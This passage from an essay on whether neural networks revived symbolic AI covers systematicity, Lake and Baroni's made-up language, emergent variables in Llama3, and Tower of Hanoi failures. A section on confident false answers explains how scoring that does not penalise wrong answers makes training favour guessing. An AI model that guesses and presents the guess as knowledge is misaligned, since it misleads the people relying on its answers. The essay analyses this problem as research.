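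The natural-language results do fit the design in which a network writes symbols for itself. Each line of working becomes part of the input for the next, so the network can store intermediate results in the text and build on them.

### Language as the symbol system

Rothschild defends a version of the symbolic case that needs no rules around the network. On his account, the last decade of AI amounts to an enormous experiment in cognitive science. It vindicated networks as the architecture, the machinery that does the computing. But it also showed the power of one symbolic medium, natural language. His argument runs as follows:

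1. Language models reason reasonably well across many subjects, including physical objects, other people's aims and numbers, and can combine several of these in one inference.
2. Networks without extensive training on language do not, however impressive they are at recognising faces or playing go.
3. The best explanation is that language leaves out most irrelevant detail, which makes general inference computationally feasible.

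The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits of storage. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12 million, or 60,000 times as many. The video also shows the thief's coat and the colour of the bicycle, but someone who only needs to work out how to get home can ignore both. A network predicting the next word chooses among far fewer possibilities than one predicting the next frame, and people care about most of them. Compactness isn't enough by itself, since chess notation is even more compact but can only describe chess.

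Marcus wants symbolic machinery that applies explicit rules, whereas Rothschild's symbols are sentences, processed by a network with no stated rules of inference. Rothschild brings back early AI's explicit, human-readable symbols, but only as the network's input and output, and he leaves open what happens in between. He also accepted in 2025 that language models were weak at careful logic and mathematics, which the olympiad results have since made out of date. His remark that training a network is a very inefficient way to get a calculator still holds.

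The third claim may not follow from the second. Text is compact, but people have also used it to record what they know and how they reasoned about almost everything. A network might reason broadly because it learned from that record, and the compactness of text might matter much less. No video archive contains a comparable record, so comparing text models with video models can't separate the two explanations. As Rothschild acknowledges, animals and infants also reason about causes, places and other creatures without words, so language cannot be necessary for every mind that reasons across several subjects.

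He names results that would prove him wrong about machines. One is a system with no language training that continues videos in ways that show a good grasp of causes, intentions and numbers. Another is a system that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. LeCun's company is trying to build something close to the first, with world models that learn from video and spatial data. If these models acquire general common sense without text, that will show that the symbolic medium was convenient but not necessary.

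## Whether trained networks contain symbol-like structure

Engineers do not put symbols inside a neural network, but training might produce them anyway. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) contrasts language models with SOAR, a program that stores and manipulates explicit symbols in its memory. Nothing in a language model's design or training explicitly rewards it for forming symbols. If symbols form anyway, Newell and Simon may have been right that general intelligence needs a physical symbol system, and wrong only in expecting people to build one by hand. If networks reason well without symbols, the hypothesis is false. Marcus's case for hybrids also depends on whether networks form symbols, because he wants symbolic programs to supply something he thinks networks lack.

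### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The best-known argument that networks lack the right structure dates from 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, started from systematicity, the property that a mind able to think one thought can also think its rearrangements. With "John saw Mary" as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who can think that John saw Mary can also think that Mary saw John.
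2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbolic theories explain it by giving thoughts parts. Both thoughts contain representations of John, Mary and seeing, and the same rules combine them, so a mind equipped for one thought is equipped for the other.
4. A network need not have such parts. One unit could represent "John saw Mary" and an unrelated unit "Mary saw John", and an engineer could build a network with only the first.
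5. So network theories leave systematicity unexplained, unless the network is running a symbolic system. In that case the symbolic theory does the explaining.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a mind without such parts to a phrase book. A traveller can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say the first can also say the second. The same goes for inference. Anyone who can conclude that John went to the store from a sentence listing him among two people who went, and from one listing him among four, can also conclude it from one listing him among three.

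They accepted that networks could describe how a brain runs a symbolic system, as a circuit diagram describes how a computer runs a program. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building a symbolic system inside the network isn't an alternative to the symbolic theory.

Good behaviour alone would therefore not have satisfied Fodor and Pylyshyn. An engineer could make it a policy to add a "Mary saw John" unit to every network with a "John saw Mary" unit, and the network would behave systematically. They replied that it is "not enough just to stipulate systematicity", because something has to enforce it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the difference with a language of four sentences: *a* sees *a*, *a* sees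 *b*, *b* sees *a* and *b* sees *b*. A mind that stored these as a list would never make a mistake, but a list could just as well have three entries, so it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks because, as Goodale and Mascarenhas concede, a symbolic system can have gaps too if its designer adds a rule that only certain names may come first. Symbols therefore make systematicity the default but don't guarantee it. It is still fair to say that network theories need an extra assumption where symbolic theories need none, but that is far from showing that the mind can't be a network.

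### Smolensky's reply with vectors

Step 4 assumes that the network's states for the two thoughts need not have anything in common. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* showed how a network can hold a structure with recoverable parts even though no unit is dedicated to a single part. Each part consists of a filler, such as John, and a role, such as the one who sees, both represented as vectors. The network binds them by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role (the tensor product), then adds up the bindings.

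Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the role of seer (1, 1) and the role of seen (1, −1). Each binding is then a grid of four numbers, written here as two rows separated by a slash.

| Step | John saw Mary | Mary saw John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bind a filler to "seer" | John: 1, 1 / 2, 2 | Mary: 3, 3 / 1, 1 |
| Bind a filler to "seen" | Mary: 3, −3 / 1, −1 | John: 1, −1 / 2, −2 |
| Add the two | 4, −2 / 3, 1 | 4, 2 / 3, −1 |

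We can find who did the seeing in the first sentence by multiplying each row of the sum by the seer vector, entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by 2 (the seer vector's squared length, 1² + 1²). The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same steps with the vector for "seen" give (3, 1), the vector for Mary. Without roles, we couldn't recover who saw whom, because John plus Mary is (4, 3) either way.

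Each of the four numbers in the sum depends on both people, so the representation is distributed. It also has structure, since the two sentences have the same parts in different roles. The filler of each role can be recovered exactly as long as each role has one filler and no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. When a structure has too many roles for the network, recovery becomes gradually less accurate rather than failing at a fixed limit.

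This shows that distributed patterns can have parts, but it doesn't escape the dilemma, because a critic can say that Smolensky designed a symbolic system and spread it over some units. But he also wanted a network to process a whole structure at once, weighing many constraints in parallel, whereas a classical program makes one small change after another. The method shows what a network can represent. Whether ordinary training leads a network to represent things that way is a separate empirical question.

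### Lake and Baroni's made-up language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether the right training could make an ordinary network behave systematically. They invented a language in which four words each stand for a coloured circle and three words transform what is next to them. The real words were nonsense such as "dax" and "fep", but English labels make the rules easier to follow:

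- "thrice" repeats the colour before it three times;
- "surround" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it;
- "after" swaps whatever stands on its two sides, and applies last.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new instructions. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so the test was the first time people had to combine it with the other words.

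Here A is a colour from the combined examples, and B is the colour shown only by itself. In "A surround B after B thrice", "A surround B" gives A B A and "B thrice" gives B B B. "After" reverses the order of these two parts, so the answer is B B B A B A. Someone who has grasped the three rules can work this out without practising on this string.

The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small puzzles, each in its own randomly generated language. The input for each puzzle contained both the examples and a new instruction. Memorising the meanings of words didn't help, because they changed from puzzle to puzzle, so the network could reduce its error only by getting better at working out a language from its examples. The weights stayed fixed during the test.

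People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. In the best training run, the network got everything right when it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one. The network scored close to people partly because Lake and Baroni had also trained it on people's typical mistakes, at roughly the human rate.

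The effect of the training itself is clearer on an existing benchmark, where a program sees one example of a new verb, "jump", and then has to follow instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99 per cent of these wrong, while one with the new kind of training got 0.22 per cent wrong. But the network with the new training still failed every time on another part of the benchmark, which required longer answers than it had practised.

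Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their human results complicate the challenge, because people were wrong in about a fifth of cases. A common mistake was to translate each word into one coloured circle, even the word meaning "thrice". Step 1 of the 1988 argument therefore describes what people are able to do more accurately than what they actually do on a given occasion.

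### The retest

Lake and Baroni trained one version of their network only on correct answers and described it as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that version, keeping the original examples but changing the final instruction. They tried 100 random instructions, each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 instructions, under some assignments for 24 and under none for 25.

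The network got "A surround B after B thrice" right in 1,993 of 4,320 assignments. In 1,045 others its answer fitted a different grouping of the words, with "surround" applied last, and in the remaining 1,282 it fitted no possible grouping. Success even depended on which colour had appeared only by itself, at 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples raised the number of correct answers to 2,785. Yet the network coped with "B surround B after B thrice" in the same languages, which comes close to understanding "John saw Mary" without understanding "Mary saw John".

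Goodale and Mascarenhas also replaced "thrice" with other repetition rules. The network could learn to repeat something two to eight times, though it did less well towards eight. It couldn't learn to repeat something once or nine times. The rules in its training puzzles had always produced between two and eight circles. A new network trained without any rules of length four couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training had included rules of lengths three and five.

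The failures at one and nine confirm a limit that Lake and Baroni had already stated, that the method doesn't carry over to puzzles outside the range of training. The 49 unreliable instructions count more against the method, because they lie inside that range. But Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new instructions, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. They are surely right about repeating something nine times, but it is less obvious for the longer strings, given how many mistakes people made on the original ones.

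Goodale and Mascarenhas draw a much wider conclusion, that current networks without specially built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their evidence for the first claim is one very small network and a figure from Lake and Baroni's supplement, in which GPT-4 got 58 per cent on the made-up language. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and today's models are far better at tasks of this kind. They write long programs and formal proofs, in which new combinations of symbols have to obey the rules exactly. These successes don't show that a model applies rules correctly every time, because proof checkers weed out failed attempts, but they do make it hard to maintain that large networks can't behave systematically. Better scores don't affect the second claim, that these networks don't explain systematicity.

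### Symbols as a description of the task

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue instead that critics have compared networks with an ideal of rule-following that people don't meet either. For example, knowledge of the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. Networks also produce sentence structures that are absent from their training data, as in about 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model. Griffiths and colleagues grant that a gap between networks and people remains, since a change of capitalisation or a misspelling can alter how a model responds to a dangerous request. But if networks with no built-in symbols behave roughly as people do, that behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols in the human mind.

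Griffiths and colleagues propose to end the dispute using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. In the made-up language, the rules for "thrice", "surround" and "after" determine the right answer, so they belong to the computational level. A person or a network might reach that answer by applying the rules one by one, or by some other process that nearly always gives the same result. They suggest that symbols belong at the computational level and that networks increasingly give the better account of the algorithm.

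This would explain why rules of grammar and logic describe people so well but never quite exactly. It also doesn't rule out Newell and Simon's view. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks show these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, including language, mathematics and computer code. They also accept that a network might turn out to implement a symbolic system at the algorithmic level. Behaviour can't show whether it does, so researchers have started looking at what happens between the input and the output.

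### Variables inside a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, as it completed patterns of words. Given "cat dog cat", "sun pen sun" and "key cup", it should continue with "key", because the examples follow the rule ABA. If they followed ABB, the answer would be "cup". The words are random, so knowing which words tend to occur together doesn't help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

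Yang and colleagues traced the work to three groups of attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within each example. They mark the third word by its role, A if it repeats the first word and B if it repeats the second.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these marks to predict the role of the missing word, in this case A.
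3. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, "key", and pass it on to the output.

An ordinary program does much the same when it looks up the value of a variable.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used pairs such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but that final "cat" has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the heads' activity from one case into the other moved the model's output towards the answer the other rule would give. Switching off the most important heads in each group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost none were left on.

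This is strong evidence that a network can acquire something like variables that nobody built in. It contradicts Marcus's 2001 claim that symbol processing has to be innate, and Yang and colleagues see it as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the model developed a kind of symbol processing to solve the problem. But these variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' output still carries some information about the particular words, whereas a MYCIN rule applied in the same way to every organism that met its conditions. The task is also very simple. Griffiths and colleagues mention another set of cooperating heads, which supplies the missing name in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ...". That set fails after small changes to the sentence's grammar.

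The result supports distributed representation, because role A is a pattern over the many numbers in a head's output rather than a single unit or label. Smolensky proposed this kind of arrangement, with roles and fillers both coded as vectors, although Yang and colleagues did not show that the model binds them by multiplication, as he suggested. Symbolic AI's assumption about explicit symbols was therefore partly right about function, since the model represents a role whatever word fills it, but wrong about form, since the representation was not explicit and took several kinds of experiment to find.

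### Varied training as the missing mechanism

Webb, one of Yang's co-authors, then studied where such variables come from. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. They measured the average difference in a network's activity between ABA and ABB examples, then added it to the network's activity while the network processed a new example. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means the network represents the rule in a way that works for any words.

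| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Different words | 0% with 50 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Rules, using 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Words that always had the same role | Near 0% if all did | 98% if none did |

In the last row, networks trained on words that always had the same role got nearly all the ordinary test questions right, but most had learned a shortcut and did not represent the rule. Li and Webb exposed the shortcut by swapping the words' roles, which made networks with a small vocabulary fail. Two networks can therefore behave alike on a test but work differently inside, a distinction that Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted on. In the small-vocabulary networks, further training replaced the shortcut with the rule long after they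 had learned to give the right answers.

The network's design mattered much less. Even a network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five training runs, though it needed about twice as many steps as a transformer to learn the task.

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that classical architecture was the only known mechanism that could produce pervasive systematicity. Varied training now looks like another, though neither guarantees it. When the words and rules vary enough, shortcuts stop working, and a network keeps its error low by learning the general rule. This account predicts that networks will be systematic where their training was varied and have gaps where it was narrow. Lake and Baroni's network, which could repeat a colour eight times but not nine, fits this prediction.

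It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. Li and Webb's transformers developed only the symbol abstraction heads. Instead of the other two kinds, they used a rotation. The two words of the unfinished example start out in separate parts of the network's activity, and the rule determines which word ends up in the part the output is read from. Li and Webb suspect that more rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, might cause the other two kinds of heads to develop.

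### Neurons with one main job

Other researchers study a network's single units, or neurons. The standard view has been that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so people can interpret only patterns across many neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate treats positive and negative activity separately, so a neuron may have one job when its activity is positive and another when it is negative. In November Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which is compatible with Cammarata's estimate.

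The new findings count against a strong version of distributed representation, in which the concepts that share a unit are unrelated, but not against the idea that each concept is a pattern over many units. In Smolensky's past-tense example, each unit had a describable function, detecting a certain combination of sounds, and "go" was still a pattern over many units. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes something similar in vision models, where "rabbit" takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

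If individual neurons each responded mainly to one concept, networks would be easier to interpret than Smolensky's followers expected, but that alone wouldn't make them symbol systems. A neuron that responds to dogs is at most a label. A symbol system must also combine labels in a way that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", and the evidence that networks do this comes from attention heads, not single neurons. Researchers may well be able to identify the concepts a network is using some time before they can explain how it combines them.

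## Whether the failures of early AI have returned

Another way to compare the two approaches is by how they fail. Researchers traced four failures of early AI to its assumptions: people had to enter knowledge by hand, the number of possibilities grew unmanageably large, programs were brittle, and they lacked common sense. If the assumptions changed, these failures should have disappeared or taken a different form. But two systems can fail alike for different reasons, so a shared failure is evidence of a shared assumption only if it has the same cause in both.

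### Knowledge entered by hand

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of a few hundred rules that people had typed in. Current models pick up far more from text than anyone could type. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions in six fields, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 67 per cent of them right.

Yet developers also pay physicians, lawyers and programmers to write sample answers, problems and marking schemes. They also build practice environments, such as imitations of office software in which a program checks whether the model finished the job. A marking scheme for a blood infection might give two points for requesting the right culture and three for naming the organism, and deduct five for prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to. Much of this content is similar to what MYCIN's programmers wrote into its rules.

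Experts, though, no longer have to spell out in rules how to reach an answer. They only have to write a marking scheme that separates good answers from bad ones, which they can often do without being able to explain how they reach their own. The finished model doesn't use the scheme, and what it learned may carry over to cases that nobody marked.

Developers face some of the same costs as MYCIN's builders, because each field needs its own specialists and somebody has to revise the material when practice changes. The comparison with MYCIN therefore depends on whether training a model in ten fields makes the eleventh cheaper to add. If it doesn't, developers are entering expertise field by field again, in a more flexible format. The models' breadth suggests that a good deal carries over between fields, but developers publish too little about their spending on each field for outsiders to measure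 how much.

Robotics is closer to the old pattern of entering knowledge by hand. In the experiments in *SkipVLA* (2026), people steered a robot by remote control through 50 demonstrations of each task before the models could attempt it. The reduced need for hand-entered knowledge is therefore evidence of a break with early AI in text-based work, but much weaker evidence of one in work with robot arms.

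### The combinatorial explosion

Combinatorial explosion is a property of problems, so no change of assumptions could remove it. A system can only get better at picking the few possibilities worth trying. Early planning programs used heuristics that people wrote, and researchers have spent decades refining their descendants, called classical planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) compared these planners with language models on 360 newly made tasks and checked every plan with a program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none.

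Corrêa then replaced the meaningful names in the task descriptions with arbitrary strings, as would happen to "truck" and "drive" in a delivery problem. A classical planner treats names as labels, so the change doesn't affect it. The language models did worse, although Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed competitive. The models apparently use knowledge of trucks and roads to choose what to try first, much as Newell and Simon's chess masters relied on familiar patterns.

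Each approach still left about a third of the tasks unsolved. I don't count this as evidence for or against a break with early AI's assumptions, because the old obstacle remains and learned guidance helps with it about as much as hand-written guidance does.

### Apple's Tower of Hanoi test

The best-known evidence that AI is still brittle comes from a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then put the others back on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

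In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi because adding disks makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules. They tested models that write out their reasoning at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The models did well with few disks, began to fail at seven or eight, and soon scored close to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

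Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised three main objections:

- *Length*: the models stop because the list is too long. This is weak. By Lawsen's own estimate 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.
- *Impossible puzzles*: the Apple team also used a river-crossing puzzle, and its larger versions had no solution. This is correct, and the revised paper leaves those versions out. But the models were already failing at a solvable version with three pairs of people.
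- *Programs*: when Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test reasoning, and that a student who uses software to do an integral hasn't shown any understanding of integration.

The accumulation of small errors explains much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 to the power of the number of moves, which is 73 per cent for five disks, 28 per cent for seven, 8 per cent for eight and under 1 per cent for nine. The fall looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea on a ten-disk puzzle with the disks' labels shuffled, to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy fell as expected if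 small random errors accumulate.

Some of the errors, however, are not random. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It solved the 31-move version almost every time, yet failed at a river crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, perhaps because the web has fewer worked examples of river crossings. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found similar unevenness in a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. The models had no trouble with most steps, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each failed more than half the time on a few particular steps, and different models mostly failed on different steps.

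Ordinary software can remove errors that are small and scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. Its system asked for one move at a time, repeated each request, and chose among the answers by vote. Pushkin and Abbé point out that voting fails on the hard steps of the checkers puzzle, because the model keeps giving the same wrong move.

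Newer models can handle harder puzzles before their accuracy collapses. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of six models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent overall, but every model collapsed at some level of difficulty. Utsho and colleagues take sudden collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but their own formula for accumulating errors also predicts a sudden fall. Long solutions are hard for people to check too. The paper's worked example of a water-jug puzzle stops one pour short of the goal. In the autumn, Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol playing a game in which players change the rules by pushing words around.

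Early AI did not fail in this way. The General Problem Solver could solve small versions of the Tower of Hanoi in the 1960s, and a few lines of code that follow the method above will never make a wrong move, however many disks there are. A system that can write that code but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself is unreliable in a way that MYCIN was not. The Apple result, which Marcus called a knockout blow for language models, is therefore evidence that today's AI rests on different assumptions from symbolic AI.

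### The Tufts robot study

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University adapted the puzzle for a simulated robot arm, with blocks in place of disks. They tested π0, an open-weight model that turns camera images and a written command into movements, after training it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them full three-block solutions. They compared it with a hybrid in which a classical planner chose the moves and small neural networks carried them out. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, with labels assigned by people. They also tested a second version of π0 that was given a correct plan, one command at a time.

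Three blocks take seven moves and four take fifteen. The "predicted" columns below show how often each system would succeed if it were as likely to get each move right as it is when tested on a single move.

| System | Single move | Three blocks, predicted | Three blocks, actual | Four blocks, predicted | Four blocks, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 alone | 87% | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
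| π0 with a correct plan | 60% | 3% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 99% | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |

The gap on three blocks, 95 per cent against 34, is therefore close to what we would expect from the single-move scores. It mostly reflects how well each system picks up and puts down a block. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures more to movement errors than to planning, and π0 did poorly even with a correct plan.

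The result on four blocks is more informative, because both versions of π0 appeared to repeat the three-block routine, which starts by moving the first block to what is now the wrong place. This is the kind of brittleness early AI had, and it is evidence against a break between early AI and today's. Lake and Baroni's small network had similar failures just outside its training range.

Marcus thinks the study vindicates Apple's, but it didn't test a leading language model as the robot's controller. It used GPT-5 only to plan from pictures, and 84 per cent of the plans were optimal and the rest invalid. Results with other robot models are mixed. *SkipVLA* found that a classical planner improved two newer models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on three real tasks and saved energy. But in *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a robot model's success on long simulated tasks from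 17.3 to 97.6 per cent, and the model still worked from text and images alone. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, still call such models brittle in long procedures.

Outside robotics, simple changes to a puzzle are now less likely to reveal brittleness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar games and wrote them down as logical rules.

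### Common sense

Early programs had only the common sense that people typed in. A standard way to test whether a program had more was to ask it what a pronoun refers to. In an example from Terry Winograd, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councillors. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentence pairs, on the theory that a program would need knowledge of the world to pass.

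In a 2016 competition the best program got 58 per cent of similar questions right, not far above guessing. By 2019 language models trained further on pronoun questions were getting about 90 per cent, without a store of common-sense facts like Cyc's. Some questions could be answered from word associations alone. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can choose "lions" just because "predators" often appears near that word. On WinoGrande, a much larger set from which researchers had removed many such giveaways, a leading model at the time scored 79 per cent and people scored 94.

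Several of the test's supporters, including Marcus, later agreed that language models had defeated it, but not that the models had common sense. They were right to separate the two, because inferring general common sense from success on one kind of question would be another first-step fallacy. But the test's premise that statistics about text would not be enough to pass it turned out to be wrong.

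Later models also do well on questions about what other people believe. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to predict where Sally will look for it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at this than earlier models, even when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

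Today's models still fail in many ways. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review from Caltech and Stanford, brings together cases that researchers had mostly studied separately. They range from everyday judgement and formal logic to reasoning about physical objects, and include models that change their answer when the wording changes slightly. Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, takes the review as proof of major problems everywhere its authors looked. But they were looking for failures, so the review shows the variety of mistakes without being a good guide to how often current models make them. People no longer have to write down common sense for the machine, and to that extent it is evidence that today's AI rests on different assumptions from early AI.

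### Confident false answers

Some failures are new. In the "reversal curse", a model trained on sentences naming a celebrity's mother may be unable to name the mother's famous child. A symbolic database does not have this problem because it stores the relation once and can look it up from either person's name.

The most important new failure is that language models invent facts. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, someone could trace the mistake to a rule or to the physician's input. A language model can produce a plausible date or citation that nobody gave it. This follows from training a network to continue text, so it is evidence that today's AI rests on different assumptions, though not that the new method is better.

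Scoring can make this worse by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so training will favour guessing. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the same guess averages −0.8, and declining is better because it still earns 0. Artificial Analysis scores AA-Omniscience in the second way.

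Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67 per cent of the questions right and has an overall score of 43, which is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. It therefore got about 24 per cent of all the questions wrong and declined about 9 per cent, so its hallucination rate is roughly 73 per cent (24 out of 33). The lowest rates were 1 per cent for MiniCPM5-1B, 12 per cent for G9v3-3B and 13 per cent for G9v3-39A5B.

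With a spread that wide, guessing can't be a fixed property of neural networks, and developers can evidently train much of it away. But a low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B is very small, and any model can reach a rate of 1 per cent by declining nearly every question it can't answer. Overall scores have improved since the test came out in November 2025, when only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44.

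## What would count as evidence of approaching general intelligence

Most failures of current systems differ from those of symbolic AI, which is some evidence that the assumptions changed. Whether the new systems are approaching general intelligence is a separate matter, and people can combine the two answers in four ways:

| | Approaching general intelligence | Not approaching it |
| --- | --- | --- |
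| **New assumptions** | Learning was the missing ingredient, and more of it will do the rest | Learning was the right idea, but predicting text is the wrong thing to learn |
| **Old assumptions** | Intelligence does need symbols, and large networks form them in training | Old and new AI both leave out the body and needs that intelligence depends on |

Sutton and LeCun hold roughly the top-right view about language models, and Fjelland's view is close to the bottom-right one. Few people defend the bottom-left view, but Yang and colleagues found variable-like structure inside a language model, which gives it some support.

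All four combinations of answers are consistent, because one question is about what researchers assume and the other is about what their machines will be able to do. Engineers can build a working machine with a wrong theory of why it works, or have the right theory but lack the computing power to use it.

### The first-step fallacy

People usually argue that AI is approaching general intelligence by pointing to its recent successes. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 and later lost faith in the project, was an early critic of this inference. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he argued that going from nothing to a bad performance is usually a much smaller step than going from a bad performance to a correct one. People who see a computer do something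 for the first time, even badly, tend to assume that it will do it well in time.

Bar-Hillel's example in 1967 was chess. A program that plays the first six or seven moves well can't necessarily play the rest of the game. The day before his talk, Papert had praised a strong program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Bar-Hillel admitted to the audience that he seemed to be wrong. Later he went to MIT and played it. The program followed standard openings until the tenth move, when Bar-Hillel deliberately made a move that no expert would recommend. It computed for about a minute and a half, instead of the usual second or so, and made a terrible reply. This was only one game, but it was a sensible way to check whether an early success extends further.

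Dreyfus took up the term. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes his 2012 description of the fallacy as the belief that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" towards intelligence from the start, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but its method stops working at the top of the tree. The comparison explains the mistake well, but it can't show that a particular AI method will reach a similar limit, which is what people disagree about.

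### Early forecasts and what happened

In November 1957 Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in an address that he and Newell published jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the predictions.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
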